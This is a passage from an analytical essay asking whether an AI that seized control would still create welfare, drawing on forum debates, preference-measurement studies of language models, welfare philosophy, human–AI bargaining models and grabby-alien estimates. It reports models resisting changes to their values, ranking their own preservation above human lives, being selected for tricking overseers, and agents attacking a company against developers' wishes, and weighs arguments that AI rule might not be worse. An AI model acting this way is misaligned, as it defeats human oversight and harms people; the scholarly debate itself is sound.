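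Christiano seems right that nobody can be very sure a mind with messy preferences would have exactly zero concern. But what he calls kindness would produce little optimized value, because an AI could help existing creatures without making any new happy minds. A trillionth of its resources would also be too little, since the break-even share in the earlier illustrative numbers was one part in 100 million, which is 10,000 times larger. The millionth that Christiano attributes to humans would be 100 times the break-even share, but only if all of it went to minds built to be happy.

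In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he expects a very capable mind to lose its kindness toward existing creatures when it reflects on that kindness. He suspects that he himself would end up giving beings alive in 2022 no more weight than beings that could exist instead. This would be bad for people alive now, but it could be good for optimized value, because an AI that cared about possible minds might create very happy ones. Habryka speculates, however, that a language model's ideal human might be a mind that produces internet text even better than humans do, and such a mind might feel nothing.

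### Estimates of the value that would remain

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought that an AI that took over would achieve perhaps 10–30% of the value of human control, and that aliens would achieve 50–90%. He gave these estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum in a reply to Matthew Barnett, who was considering writing a critique of the usual arguments about AI catastrophe.

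Greenblatt ranked aliens higher partly because they are in a position similar to ours. He thought that if we would want aliens in that position to treat us well, we should be fairly willing to swap places. He also gave less weight to any of his own values that seemed to be accidents of how life evolved on Earth. He described AI training much less favorably, imagining a system that spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality web text and generated data. Developers then select it aggressively for results, including results it gets by tricking its overseers. He called this scenario somewhat worse than the median case he expected.

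Barnett found the ranking bizarre. AIs learn from human data, and humans will presumably try hard to align them, whereas nothing pushes aliens toward human values. He compared it to preferring aliens to our own genetically engineered descendants. Greenblatt replied that he was only considering AIs that had taken over, and that a takeover is strong evidence that their creators failed to make them as intended. Barnett didn't think the evidence was strong. He pointed out that evolution and culture also reward deception, and that humans often misrepresent what they would do with absolute power.

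Barnett and Greenblatt agreed more on the size of the loss than on its causes. Barnett estimated that unaligned AIs built tomorrow would have 15% of the value of aligned ones built at the same time, but he had not thought much about the exact numbers. Greenblatt said he had spent perhaps one day on the whole question.

If these guesses are even roughly right, a future controlled by AI could contain a lot of optimized value. Suppose human control would achieve only 1% of possible welfare, and AI control a tenth of that. If all of the welfare under AI control came from deliberate spending on the best minds, the AI would be spending one thousandth of its resources on them, which is 100,000 times the illustrative break-even share. But an estimate of 10% could also be an average in which one AI in ten does as well as humans and the other nine produce nothing of value.

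### Takeover by a human or by an AI

Davidson compares an AI that takes over with a human who uses AI to take over. He starts with the average case, where he expects a human-level AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does. Evolution and ordinary life often reward selfishness and cruelty, but developers can choose what to reward in a model and can monitor it far more closely than society monitors a person.

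However, the relevant AI is one that takes over, not the average one, and a takeover would show that something had already gone wrong. We also know less about AIs' values than about people's, so the spread of possibilities is wider and the bad end may be much worse. For example, humans' values might average 0 on an arbitrary scale where higher is better, with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs' values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If both follow bell curves and only those who score below −1 seize power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8, even though the typical AI is better than the typical human.

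Davidson thinks bad aims are not the main cause of an AI takeover, since an AI with good aims but no restraint might also seize power. If restraint and aims were unrelated, a takeover would reveal nothing about the AI's aims. He expects some relation, because a developer who fails to instill one may well fail to instill the other, so a takeover would lower his opinion of the AI's aims, but only moderately.

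The same selection applies to people. Davidson expects anyone who would seize absolute power to be unusually self-obsessed, and more likely than an AI to act out of sadism or revenge. On balance he leans toward preferring the AI, even one that has taken over. One reader told him that the same arguments made human takeover seem better on average to them.

Davidson himself worries most that current models are a poor guide to future ones, which may do most of their training on automatically scored work. That work rewards drives such as making steady progress, using resources well and avoiding anything the task does not strictly need. He thinks AIs trained this way could waste large parts of the future. He still expects them to keep some concern for people among their other drives, and he expects a good deal of value to result. A critic in the comments found this too optimistic, arguing that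 neural networks trained with reinforcement learning routinely pick up goals their trainers did not intend.

Others disagreed about whether today's models are nice at all. One commenter compared Anthropic's Claude to an alien who has learned that humans will kill it unless it behaves. Another answered that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become the person they were playing. This is a reasonable view of Claude in its ordinary work, but nobody has seen how a model would behave in sole charge of the world.

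### What language models prefer

Since 2025, researchers have measured what models choose when they have to weigh one outcome against another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. They showed 23 language models two at a time and asked which the model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that a model prefers x to y is:

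Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. A model's preferences are coherent if a single set of utilities predicts most of its choices.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to each other, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data, and these models were less willing to have their values changed.

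To compare different goods, the researchers fitted a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of each. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If these choices reflect real preferences, the model gives positive weight to welfare but distributes that weight in a way few people would endorse. That would fit the idea that training leaves a distorted concern for welfare better than it would fit strict indifference.

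The weights may depend on the task the model is given, though. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, asking the questions both on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest. Animals, human life and the model's own survival were among the least stable subjects. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when asked the questions on their own.

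Rewording matters less. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models' decisions varied by only 2.5% across five wordings of the same scenarios, compared with 9.3% for a questionnaire about their values. Answer length matters more. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models express in short and long answers.

A model that picks "A" also gives nothing up, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. The models preferred short tasks more strongly when the work was tedious, leaned toward questions from people in distress, and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models again had more coherent preferences, although Wang and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found only moderate coherence. Many of the preferences,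 such as a dislike of work on real estate, had no obvious source in the training objectives. Christiano's argument needs messy, unplanned preferences like these, but the dislike of real estate also fits Soares's point that what training leaves behind may be arbitrary.

It is less clear whether models would work for what they say they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) kept an open-ended task the same and changed only what the model's success would bring about, which was either a consequence it ranked high or one it ranked low. If the ranking motivated the model, blind judges should have rated its work higher when it ranked the consequence high. The paper describes a gap between models' stated preferences and their behavior. Earlier work had found that preferences matched models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.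 If an AI's concern for welfare affected what it said without affecting how hard it worked, it would be unlikely to create happy minds unprompted.

### Concern for animals and other AIs

Animals are a useful test because they are weak, cannot bargain and seldom appear in a model's instructions. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) asked models to judge 1,003 statements that express prejudice against animals. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) reports that leading models recognize such statements as speciesist but rarely condemn them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes one attempt to add the missing concern through further training, tested mainly with 26 questions about animal welfare. One of its secondary tests, of compassion toward humans, later became MORU, a benchmark of moral reasoning about humans and digital minds. All of these tests score what a model writes,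 so a model could do well on them without giving anything up for an animal.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models will use fuel to spare animals. Nine models drove tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal was in the way, the model could drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or go around it, which usually used 2 units. In one example the tank held 208 units, and every tractor had enough to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything. Kill rates ranged from 0.4% to 98.8%. Five of six reasoning models had kill rates below 6% when the instructions listed morality among the things the crew would be scored on, but all six had rates above 84% when the instructions didn't mention morality.

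Even with the moral instruction, the concern was fragile. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's kill rate from 4% to 39%, while irrelevant text of the same length had no effect. Every model also killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which Brazilek and colleagues think reflects a wish to protect the farmer's property more than it reflects compassion. The models may have treated the farm as a game, despite an instruction to act as though it were real. Still, the experiment counts against the idea that models show concern whenever it requires little sacrifice, and an AI that ruled the world would have nobody to remind it about morality.

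Models sometimes show concern for one another without being asked. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven settings. In one, a user asked for an experiment that could be bad for the AI subjects, such as giving them impossible tasks, without requesting protections or suggesting that the experiment itself could harm the subjects' welfare. In the impossible-task experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the subjects a way to leave 29% of the time, GPT-5.5 18% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Protective measures of any kind appeared in 3% of cases when the purpose was to study cheating, and in 43% when the user was merely curious to watch an AI spiral. They were more common when the user described the work as AI welfare research than when the user called it safety research or gave no reason. Claude and Gemini also treated members of their own model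 family better than other models.

Cassel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, call all of this *apparent* regard. A model that adds an exit may care about the subject, or it may avoid anything that resembles harm. The difference matters for optimized value because an AI that only avoids what resembles harm has no reason to create anyone.

### From today's models to a ruling AI

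These experiments make it harder to assume that language models have no concern left after training. They cannot show how much would remain in a far more capable successor, partly because the amounts in question are too small to measure. Even if a model had killed an animal in all 7,201 decisions that *HarvestBench* recorded, it might still be willing to use a billionth of a galaxy for animals. Nor would sparing every animal show that a model would set aside any of the galaxy for them once it had other uses for it.

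The trend with scale is also ambiguous. If models keep becoming more coherent and more resistant to change, a successor may retain whatever concern it has, but it will also retain the distortions. Developers still controlled every model in these experiments, and by Davidson's and Greenblatt's reasoning, an AI that had seized power would probably have worse values than those models.

Outside the laboratory, AIs have once acted against their developers' wishes while helping others. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The research organization METR found that agents joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the rest. Cassel and colleagues are unsure whether this was concern for anyone's welfare. The agents may have thought of the whole swarm as themselves, which would make their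 help closer to self-interest.

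## The view that the AI's own satisfaction is the value

An AI that gives no weight to anyone's welfare may still have welfare of its own. If it controls the cosmic endowment and gets what it wants, its satisfaction might be a large good that nobody set out to make. The size of that good depends on what welfare is, and on whether the AI's welfare would grow with the resources it uses.

### What the AI would need in order to fare well

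In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the main theories of welfare to *language agents*, programs that give a language model a memory and have it make plans. One such agent lived in a simulated town and had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and changed its plans to suit them. The program stored the agent's goals and observations as English sentences, which shaped its behavior. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most philosophical accounts this is enough for the agent to have beliefs and desires.

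On *desire-satisfaction theories*, a life goes well to the extent that the subject gets what it wants, so an agent with desires can fare well. On *objective-list theories*, how well a life goes depends on goods such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, and an AI might have several of these. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and adds each new skill to a library for later use.

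According to *hedonism*, only pleasure and pain matter for welfare. If pleasure is a distinctive feeling, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see little reason to think language agents have it. But many philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire. On one such account, to feel pleasure is to represent an increase in how well one's desires are satisfied overall. A programmer could bring an agent closer to meeting this condition by having it work out, after each action, how far it had advanced its goals.

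According to *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025), the leading versions of all three theories do not imply that today's systems have welfare. Another critic doubts that language agents have real beliefs and desires. These objections matter less for an AI that could run a galaxy, since it would presumably have a much richer mind. But the dispute about consciousness matters as much for such an AI as for today's systems, because a very capable AI might still feel nothing.

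Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a being can have welfare without consciousness. They imagine a zombie, which behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and then give it a single unchanging experience, such as a plain white visual field or a constant mild pleasure. It is hard to believe that the zombie's achievements and satisfied desires would then begin to benefit it. They conclude that consciousness is not a separate requirement for welfare, and that any being able to have one of the goods that make up welfare can have welfare.

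Veit, in the 2026 reply *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, objects that the added pleasure has nothing to do with the zombie's desires. If an AI wanted to help us and felt satisfaction when it succeeded, we would readily agree that success was good for it. Veit also points out that health is plausibly a welfare good, but a plant can be healthy without having any welfare. The plant example is a real difficulty for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. The helpful AI is a weaker objection because it shows only that felt satisfaction is enough for welfare, which they could accept.

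Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, takes a position between these two. He thinks a satisfied desire makes a life better only if some positive emotion lies behind it. Someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness does what she most wants, all things considered, but she still seems to give something up. The emotions may not have to be conscious. In one series of experiments, thirsty people were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them, and the faces changed how much they drank but not how they reported feeling. Mogensen gives modest credence to the idea that an unconscious being with emotions could have welfare, and is much more confident that welfare requires something like emotion. Many theories tie emotion to sensing one's own body, which would exclude AIs without bodies, though he allows that those theories may be too narrow.

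### The paperclip maximizer

On a simple desire-satisfaction theory, a paperclip maximizer with a galaxy full of paperclips is doing very well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a stricter version that excludes compulsions and habits, counting only desires the agent acts on by reasoning toward its basic goals. The paperclip maximizer clearly meets this condition, since it acts only by reasoning toward its basic goal. On Mogensen's view, the paperclips don't benefit it unless it has something like enthusiasm for them.

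Mogensen mentions that some philosophers also count a desire only if what the subject wants essentially involves the subject. If I want a distant forest to survive, for example, its survival may not make my life any better. On this view, if two AIs filled identical galaxies with paperclips, and one wanted to *make* many paperclips while the other wanted only that many exist, just the first would be better off, because only its desire involves itself.

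Suppose we drop these restrictions and say that every paperclip benefits every mind that wants paperclips by the same amount. The AI is then producing its own welfare by doing exactly what it set out to do. But it is not producing welfare efficiently, because the total also depends on how many minds there are to benefit. If a share x of resources runs minds that want paperclips, and the rest becomes paperclips, the total is proportional to:

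x(1 − x)

The product x(1 − x) is largest when x is one half, so an agent that wanted as much satisfaction as possible would devote half the endowment to minds. The paperclip maximizer wants only as many minds as it needs to make paperclips. If those minds take a millionth of its resources, x(1 − x) is about one millionth instead of a quarter, and it produces only 1/250,000 of the satisfaction it could have. The fraction is even lower if all its thinking belongs to a single mind.

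Even this may be too generous, because it assumes that a mind's welfare grows without limit as it makes more paperclips. If welfare depends on the proportion of a mind's desires that are satisfied, one mind can reach a maximum, however many galaxies it controls. An agent that cared about satisfaction would do better to create vast numbers of minds with easily satisfied desires, which the paperclip maximizer has no reason to do.

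Under hedonism, the AI's paperclips add no value unless the AI enjoys them, and it might enjoy them for only a limited time. If pleasure is the representation of an *increase* in satisfaction, the AI's pleasure stops once it has used up its metal and can't make more paperclips.

Objective-list theories give a mixed result. Turning a galaxy into paperclips would take great knowledge and might count as an achievement, but it would involve no friendship. *Perfectionism*, one version of these theories, holds that a creature fares well by developing the capacities that make it what it is, and a paperclip maximizer might be an excellent example of its kind. But these goods do not obviously grow with the endowment. The AI would learn only as much physics as it needed to make paperclips, and it might need no more for the billionth galaxy than for the first.

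### The system that maximizes its own reward

In reinforcement learning, a system's *reward* is the score it earns in training. Suppose a system comes to pursue reward for its own sake, seizes power, and sets its reward as high as it can. If high reward feels wonderful to the system, it will deliberately produce something like bliss, even though it doesn't care about welfare as such. For a hedonist, this is the most likely way for an AI indifferent to welfare to create optimized value.

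It is far from certain that reward would feel like anything. An alignment researcher who debated the question with Barnett pointed out that in current training the learning happens separately from the thinking, so the model does not receive its reward as an input. In animals, one brain has to do both, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to solve that problem, which AI developers do not have. He put the chance that something like this is right at perhaps 20%, and called the number very made up. If he is right, the system might devote a galaxy to protecting its reward and get no pleasure from it.

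The amount of bliss also depends on the system's exact goal. If its reward has a maximum, a small device may be enough to reach it, and all other resources will go into keeping the device safe. For example, if the system ruled a galaxy of 100 billion stars like the Sun and built a blissful mind with the mass of the Earth, the mind would use roughly one part in 33 quadrillion of the stars' mass, since the Sun has about 333,000 times the Earth's mass. The break-even share in the earlier illustrative numbers was one part in 100 million, more than 300 million times larger.

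Removing the maximum on reward might not help, because a system with more memory could store a reward a trillion digits long, but it need not feel better than one with ten digits. Whether a mind a million times larger can feel a million times more pleasure is an open question. If it cannot, achieving the most value by hedonist standards would take a great many minds, and a system that only wants reward for itself has little reason to make them. A system that wants as much reward as possible to exist, in any mind, would use the endowment to create rewarded minds. If those minds felt bliss, the result could be close to hedonium.

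In his reply to Barnett, Greenblatt shared Christiano's view that selfish agents would create few new beings, though he was less sure about AIs than about humans, because the answer depends on what selfishness means for an AI. He also thought current training was more likely to give AIs preferences about what happens in the world than about their own experiences. That makes a paperclip maximizer, or something like it, more likely than a reward maximizer.

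The other theories of welfare are less favorable to this case than hedonism is. An objective-list theorist may see it as an extreme version of the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience they like while they achieve nothing. On a desire-satisfaction theory, the system gets what it wants. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that drug addiction does not involve genuine attraction, because a chemical has hijacked the person's desires. A machine that has taken over its own reward signal looks like an addict in this respect, but it also looks like a careful planner, so their test does not clearly settle the matter.

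### Barnett's comparison with humans

In 2024, Barnett argued that a future run by unaligned AIs is not clearly worse than one run by humans under total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of welfare. He thinks the AIs may well be conscious. Octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, and their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Most scientific theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and machines could process information in the same way. An AI might then enjoy making paperclips much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch, and Barnett doesn't see why the person's enjoyment should matter more.

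Barnett's other main argument is about motives. Few people are total utilitarians, and when people create conscious beings on a large scale, it is usually for a purpose other than increasing welfare, such as food. Many people also want to preserve nature even where a utilitarian would build something with more welfare. AIs might lack some of these preferences. They might also pick up moral ideas from human writing and, if they were conscious, come to value conscious experience. Barnett expects humans who control AI to spend most of their wealth on their own consumption. Whether their AI workers were conscious would then depend on what was cheapest, as it would if AIs were in charge. He still thinks aligning AI is clearly valuable for people alive today.

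Greenblatt thought this comparison mostly missed the point, and replied with a version of the dilution argument. In his view, economic production will use only a tiny fraction of the available computation, and only part of that will involve minds that matter. If most beings are not workers or consumers, we can infer little about the total value from unaligned AIs satisfying their own preferences. He also said he did not understand what version of preference utilitarianism would support Barnett's argument.

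Barnett answered that he had meant to rely on consumption, which includes whatever an agent does to make itself happy, rather than on the welfare of AI workers. He saw no reason for happiness to count less because someone pursued it selfishly. He is right about any one happy mind, but Greenblatt's argument is about how many such minds there would be and how well their makers would design them.

A rough calculation shows how much the disagreement depends on the efficiency of purpose-built minds. Suppose ordinary consumption produces 1 unit of welfare per unit of resources in both civilizations, but humans spend 1% of their resources on purpose-built minds and the AIs spend nothing on them. At the earlier ratio of a million to one, the human future has about 10,000 times as much welfare as the AI future. At the brain-based ratio of 500, it has about six times as much, and Barnett's AIs could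 make up that difference if they were somewhat happier than humans or used their resources somewhat better.

The alignment researcher mentioned earlier also questioned the argument about motives. He suspects that some humans are utilitarians partly because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which AIs may lack. An AI might have fewer anti-utilitarian intuitions than we do, but it might also have fewer utilitarian ones, and an AI with neither would not be a utilitarian. This seems right, and it limits how far Barnett's case applies to a strictly indifferent ruler, since an AI with even mildly utilitarian motives is not strictly indifferent. For a strictly indifferent AI, the case rests only on the claim that the AI might be conscious and enjoy its success.

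### Christiano on preferences and experience

Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter far more than its experience, because its preferences determine what happens to everything it controls. He also disputes the comparison of AIs to children, which makes some people glad to hand the future to AIs. He thinks it is just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations, and asks us to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing something like profit.

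If satisfied desires are enough for welfare, then corporations may have welfare too, since they arguably have desires. But as Mogensen remarks, "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung." Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to exclude corporations by comparing them to puppets. When a company sues a rival, for example, the explanation involves a lawyer who has beliefs about what the company is doing. An AI that ran PepsiCo by itself would have no such puppeteer, so this reply would not exclude it.

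Barnett responds that an AI devoted to PepsiCo's profits could be conscious and enjoy earning them. That is possible, but it doesn't show there would be much enjoyment, which is what Christiano doubts. The reward maximizer isn't an exception to Christiano's claim either, even though it may want an experience. An AI that wants one mind to have the highest possible reward and an AI that wants as many such minds as possible could feel the same, but the second might produce a billion times as much bliss, only because their preferences differ.

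## The view that other agents would supply it: humans, rival AIs and aliens

Surviving humans, other AIs or aliens who care about welfare could use their own resources to promote it, or they could trade with an indifferent AI so that it uses some of its resources for this purpose. If aliens create happy minds in their own galaxies, those minds are outside the AI's domain and don't change the balance of value within it. A treaty or trade could bring about optimized value inside that domain.

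### When a stronger AI would bargain

Barnett expects a powerful AI with goals unlike ours to settle with humans more often than it attacks them. He argued this in the comments under *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024), a post sharing a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Many social scientists think rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate usually do better by trading than by fighting. Their models often assume the parties share no goals, so an AI's strange goals do not by themselves make war likely. Barnett asks people whether genetically engineered humans would try to disempower ordinary ones. Most predict trade instead. Those worried about AI attribute this to shared values, but he thinks the losses from fighting explain it better.

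A simple bargaining model indicates how much humans could get. Suppose the AI has a probability p of winning a war and taking everything, and fighting would cost it a share c of what is at stake. War is then worth p − c to the AI, and it will accept any division that gives it at least that much. The most humans can obtain is:

1 − p + c

If the AI has a 90% chance of winning a war against humans, and fighting would use up resources worth 5% of the endowment, humans can get up to 15% of the endowment by bargaining. If its chance is 99.99% and fighting would use up only 0.01%, they can get up to 0.02%. The AI bargains because it might lose or because fighting would be destructive, so it offers less as its chance of winning rises or fighting becomes less destructive.

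Even 0.02% could be a lot by the standards of the dilution argument. If humans spent 1% of that share on minds built to be happy, those minds would have two millionths of the endowment, or 200 times the illustrative break-even share of one hundred-millionth. With the brain-based ratio of 500, the same two millionths would be only a tenth of the break-even share. These minds would live in human territory rather than the AI's. Humans could also ask the AI to build tools that suffer less or to run happy minds itself, but they would have to give up something else in return.

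Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, replied that economists still don't agree on why people fight wars, when the simplest model predicts that rational parties always settle. In his example, the AI thinks it would win with 99% probability and humans think they would win with 50%. No division satisfies both unless the combined damage war would do to them is worth at least 49% of what is at stake. Barnett thought this generally made sense. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper partly inspired by an exchange between the two, concludes that such misjudgments are especially likely between humans and AIs, because AIs' abilities are hard to measure and their workings hard to interpret. It covers AIs with broadly human capabilities, so it leaves open what a far more capable one would do.

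The paper also predicts commitment problems, which seem the more serious objection over cosmic timescales. Suppose humans sign a treaty for 15% when the AI has a 90% chance of winning. A few decades later, its chance is 99.99%, and humans could bargain for only 0.02%. The AI would gain by breaking the treaty, and both sides can foresee this when they sign. Humans might keep a device that destroys valuable resources if the AI attacks, but it would have to stay effective against an AI that keeps getting smarter.

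### Institutions that the AI also needs

Barnett answers the commitment problem by arguing that AIs would live under the same laws as everyone else. In his scenario, AIs own property, earn wages and buy what they want, while humans live off their capital and public benefits. AIs need predictable laws to make long-term plans, and taking all human wealth would weaken those laws. Each generation of AIs also becomes obsolete, so AIs would not want to set a precedent for taking property from anyone obsolete.

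One critic objected that a single AI's theft would hardly affect the precedent, so each AI would have reason to steal before the others did. Barnett replied that laws and police deal with lone thieves, whereas AIs could take the property of humans as a group only by deciding to do so together, and most of them would have reason to refuse. Another critic pointed to factory-farmed animals, whose treatment is compatible with secure property rights for people. Barnett thinks the comparison fails because animals cannot sign contracts or take part in a legal system. He has a point about animals, but humans have also excluded other humans from the protection of the law while honoring contracts among themselves. AIs could likewise respect one another's property while agreeing to deny humans property rights.

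This scenario also assumes that no single AI can impose its will on everyone. Barnett notes that one could pick out a group of humans who own over 99% of the world's wealth, and that such groups do not conquer the rest. Dung replies that these groups are not unified agents. He thinks a unified agent that cared nothing for others and had enough power would plausibly take control. Shared institutions would matter to that agent only until it could do without them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* does not count AIs as taking over if they gain power by paying humans and largely keep their side of the deals. On that definition, Barnett is mostly describing an alternative to takeover.

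Humans might also use their early advantage to pay AIs to cooperate. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to prefer a small but safe payment to a gamble on seizing power. Such an AI could be worth paying even if it were misaligned, and it would have reason to believe a promise of payment because humans could easily afford the sums and it could check their record of paying. If this worked, the indifferent AI would never control the endowment, and humans would decide how much of it to spend on welfare.

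### "We don't trade with ants"

Bargaining to avoid war gives humans only what they can threaten to destroy or defend. They might do better if they had something to sell. Thompson (2025) applies the economics of rulers and subjects to an acquisitive superintelligence. If people can flee to a rival AI, each AI has to treat them well enough to keep them. If there is only one AI, it gains more by taking a share of a thriving economy than by ruining it. An AI with no long-term stake may still pay for what it takes, because people could otherwise withhold future output. In each case, people have to produce something the AI wants and cannot get more easily in another way.

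Grace (2023) disputes the usual argument that AIs wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects out of crops and carrying glue to cracks that people cannot reach. A colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, more cheaply than a person could. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want, and they may be unable to remember a bargain. Even "leave the house and we won't kill you" would benefit both sides if ants could understand it. AIs can talk to us, so communication would not be an obstacle.

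Grace concedes that AIs may eventually do everything better than humans, whereas ants can still do things we can't. Her argument is therefore most relevant to a transitional period when AIs are powerful but people still have some uses. Even if people can communicate with AIs, the AIs may not trade with them. A working dog understands commands and gets fed, but its owner decides what it receives and breeders decide what kind of dog exists. An AI that found people useful could treat them the same way.

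Even humans who were useful to the AI would add welfare mainly as a byproduct of their work, as sentient tools do. They would create deliberately optimized value only through what they did with their pay.

### Rival AIs

Other AIs might care about welfare even if the strongest one did not. As in the earlier example of a hundred agents, if one of them cared even a little, the value it created could outweigh that of all the others' tools. This value would again exist outside the indifferent AI's domain. But it is unclear how much having more AIs helps. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have increasingly similar preferences, so ten AIs trained on much the same text may be closer to one independent sample than to ten.

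Competition may also limit how much an AI that cares about welfare can devote to it. Suppose two AIs each start with 1,000 tonnes of machinery and use it to build more, so their growth rates depend on the share of output they reinvest. Reaching the mass of the Sun takes about 80 doublings. If one AI devotes 1% of its output to happy minds throughout, it will have completed only 79.2 doublings when its rival completes 80, leaving it a little over half its rival's size. That gap could be fatal if AIs can conquer smaller neighbors. An AI that devotes a millionth of its output to happy minds would be only 0.006% smaller than its rival.

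A race therefore threatens large commitments of resources more than tiny ones. A patient AI could put off making happy minds until the race was over, but living humans can't wait in the same way, because racing AIs might make the Earth uninhabitable. An AI that slowed down to protect them could lose ground to rivals that didn't. Under the same pressure, an AI that would willingly keep a bargain with humans if it ruled alone might break it because its rivals had made no such bargain.

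An indifferent AI spends nothing on welfare unless others pay it to, so competition has no other welfare spending to reduce. Competition could even increase the paid spending if AIs compete for something that humans or a caring AI can offer, as in Thompson's case of people who can flee.

### Aliens with territory of their own

An AI that defeats every rival on Earth may still meet an alien civilization. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate when and how far away such a meeting would happen. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it.

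Hanson and colleagues assume that life has to pass through several very unlikely steps to reach our level. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time t rises in proportion to tⁿ. For n = 6, their middle estimate, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Advanced life should then mostly appear late, on planets around stars that last much longer than the Sun, which makes humans seem surprisingly early. To explain this, they propose that grabby civilizations soon fill the universe and stop others from arising in their space, so anyone who finds the sky empty must have appeared before those civilizations arrived.

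They estimate n from the history of life on Earth. To estimate how often grabby civilizations arise, they assume that our date is a typical one for such a civilization to begin. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no aliens. Slow expanders would fill large patches of the sky that we would notice, but fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them before they arrive. On these assumptions, grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and ours could meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Most of these galaxies are small. The Milky Way has about as many stars as a thousand of them, so each civilization would control the equivalent of 100 to 30,000 Milky Ways.

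The estimates depend heavily on the assumption that we would notice an expanding civilization. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without lighting up or darkening whole galaxies, in which case an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence against such civilizations. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility and say expansion could then be slower. An AI from Earth might therefore have neighbors that we cannot currently see.

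The model does not imply that these neighbors care about welfare. Hanson and colleagues expect selection to favor anything that expands, regardless of its motives. Soares is fairly optimistic about aliens, but even his "wild" guess is that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Some of the neighbors could be other species' paperclip maximizers. If others do create happy minds, that value is real but lies outside the future that our AI controls.

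### What an expanding AI displaces

The AI could also reduce the value created elsewhere by taking space that others would have used. In *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources*, Riché (2025) estimates that if a civilization from Earth never existed, others would take 84% of the resources it could have claimed. This best guess is based on a model by Tristan Cook, while a conservative estimate based on earlier work by Finnveden is 64%. Accounting for stars that burn out before anyone else arrives lowers the best guess to about 79%, though this adjustment is speculative.

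These figures are averages over possible universes, and Riché gives more weight to those where our decisions affect more resources. In a very large universe there may be exact copies of us who make the same choices, and the main figures count what their descendants would gain as well as what ours would. Up to a point, universes with more civilizations contain more copies and so get more weight. If we count only our own descendants, the emptiest universes get the most weight, because our descendants would get the most territory there. The share that others would take then falls to probably less than 50% on Cook's model and less than 1% on Finnveden's. Much of the 84% therefore comes from a view about which effects of a decision to count, rather than from astronomy.

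Riché is mainly interested in human extinction, which looks less bad if other civilizations would use most of the space we left empty. An AI takeover is different because the AI occupies that space first and may defend it. It could also prevent new life from evolving on the planets it takes, as grabby civilizations do in Hanson's model.

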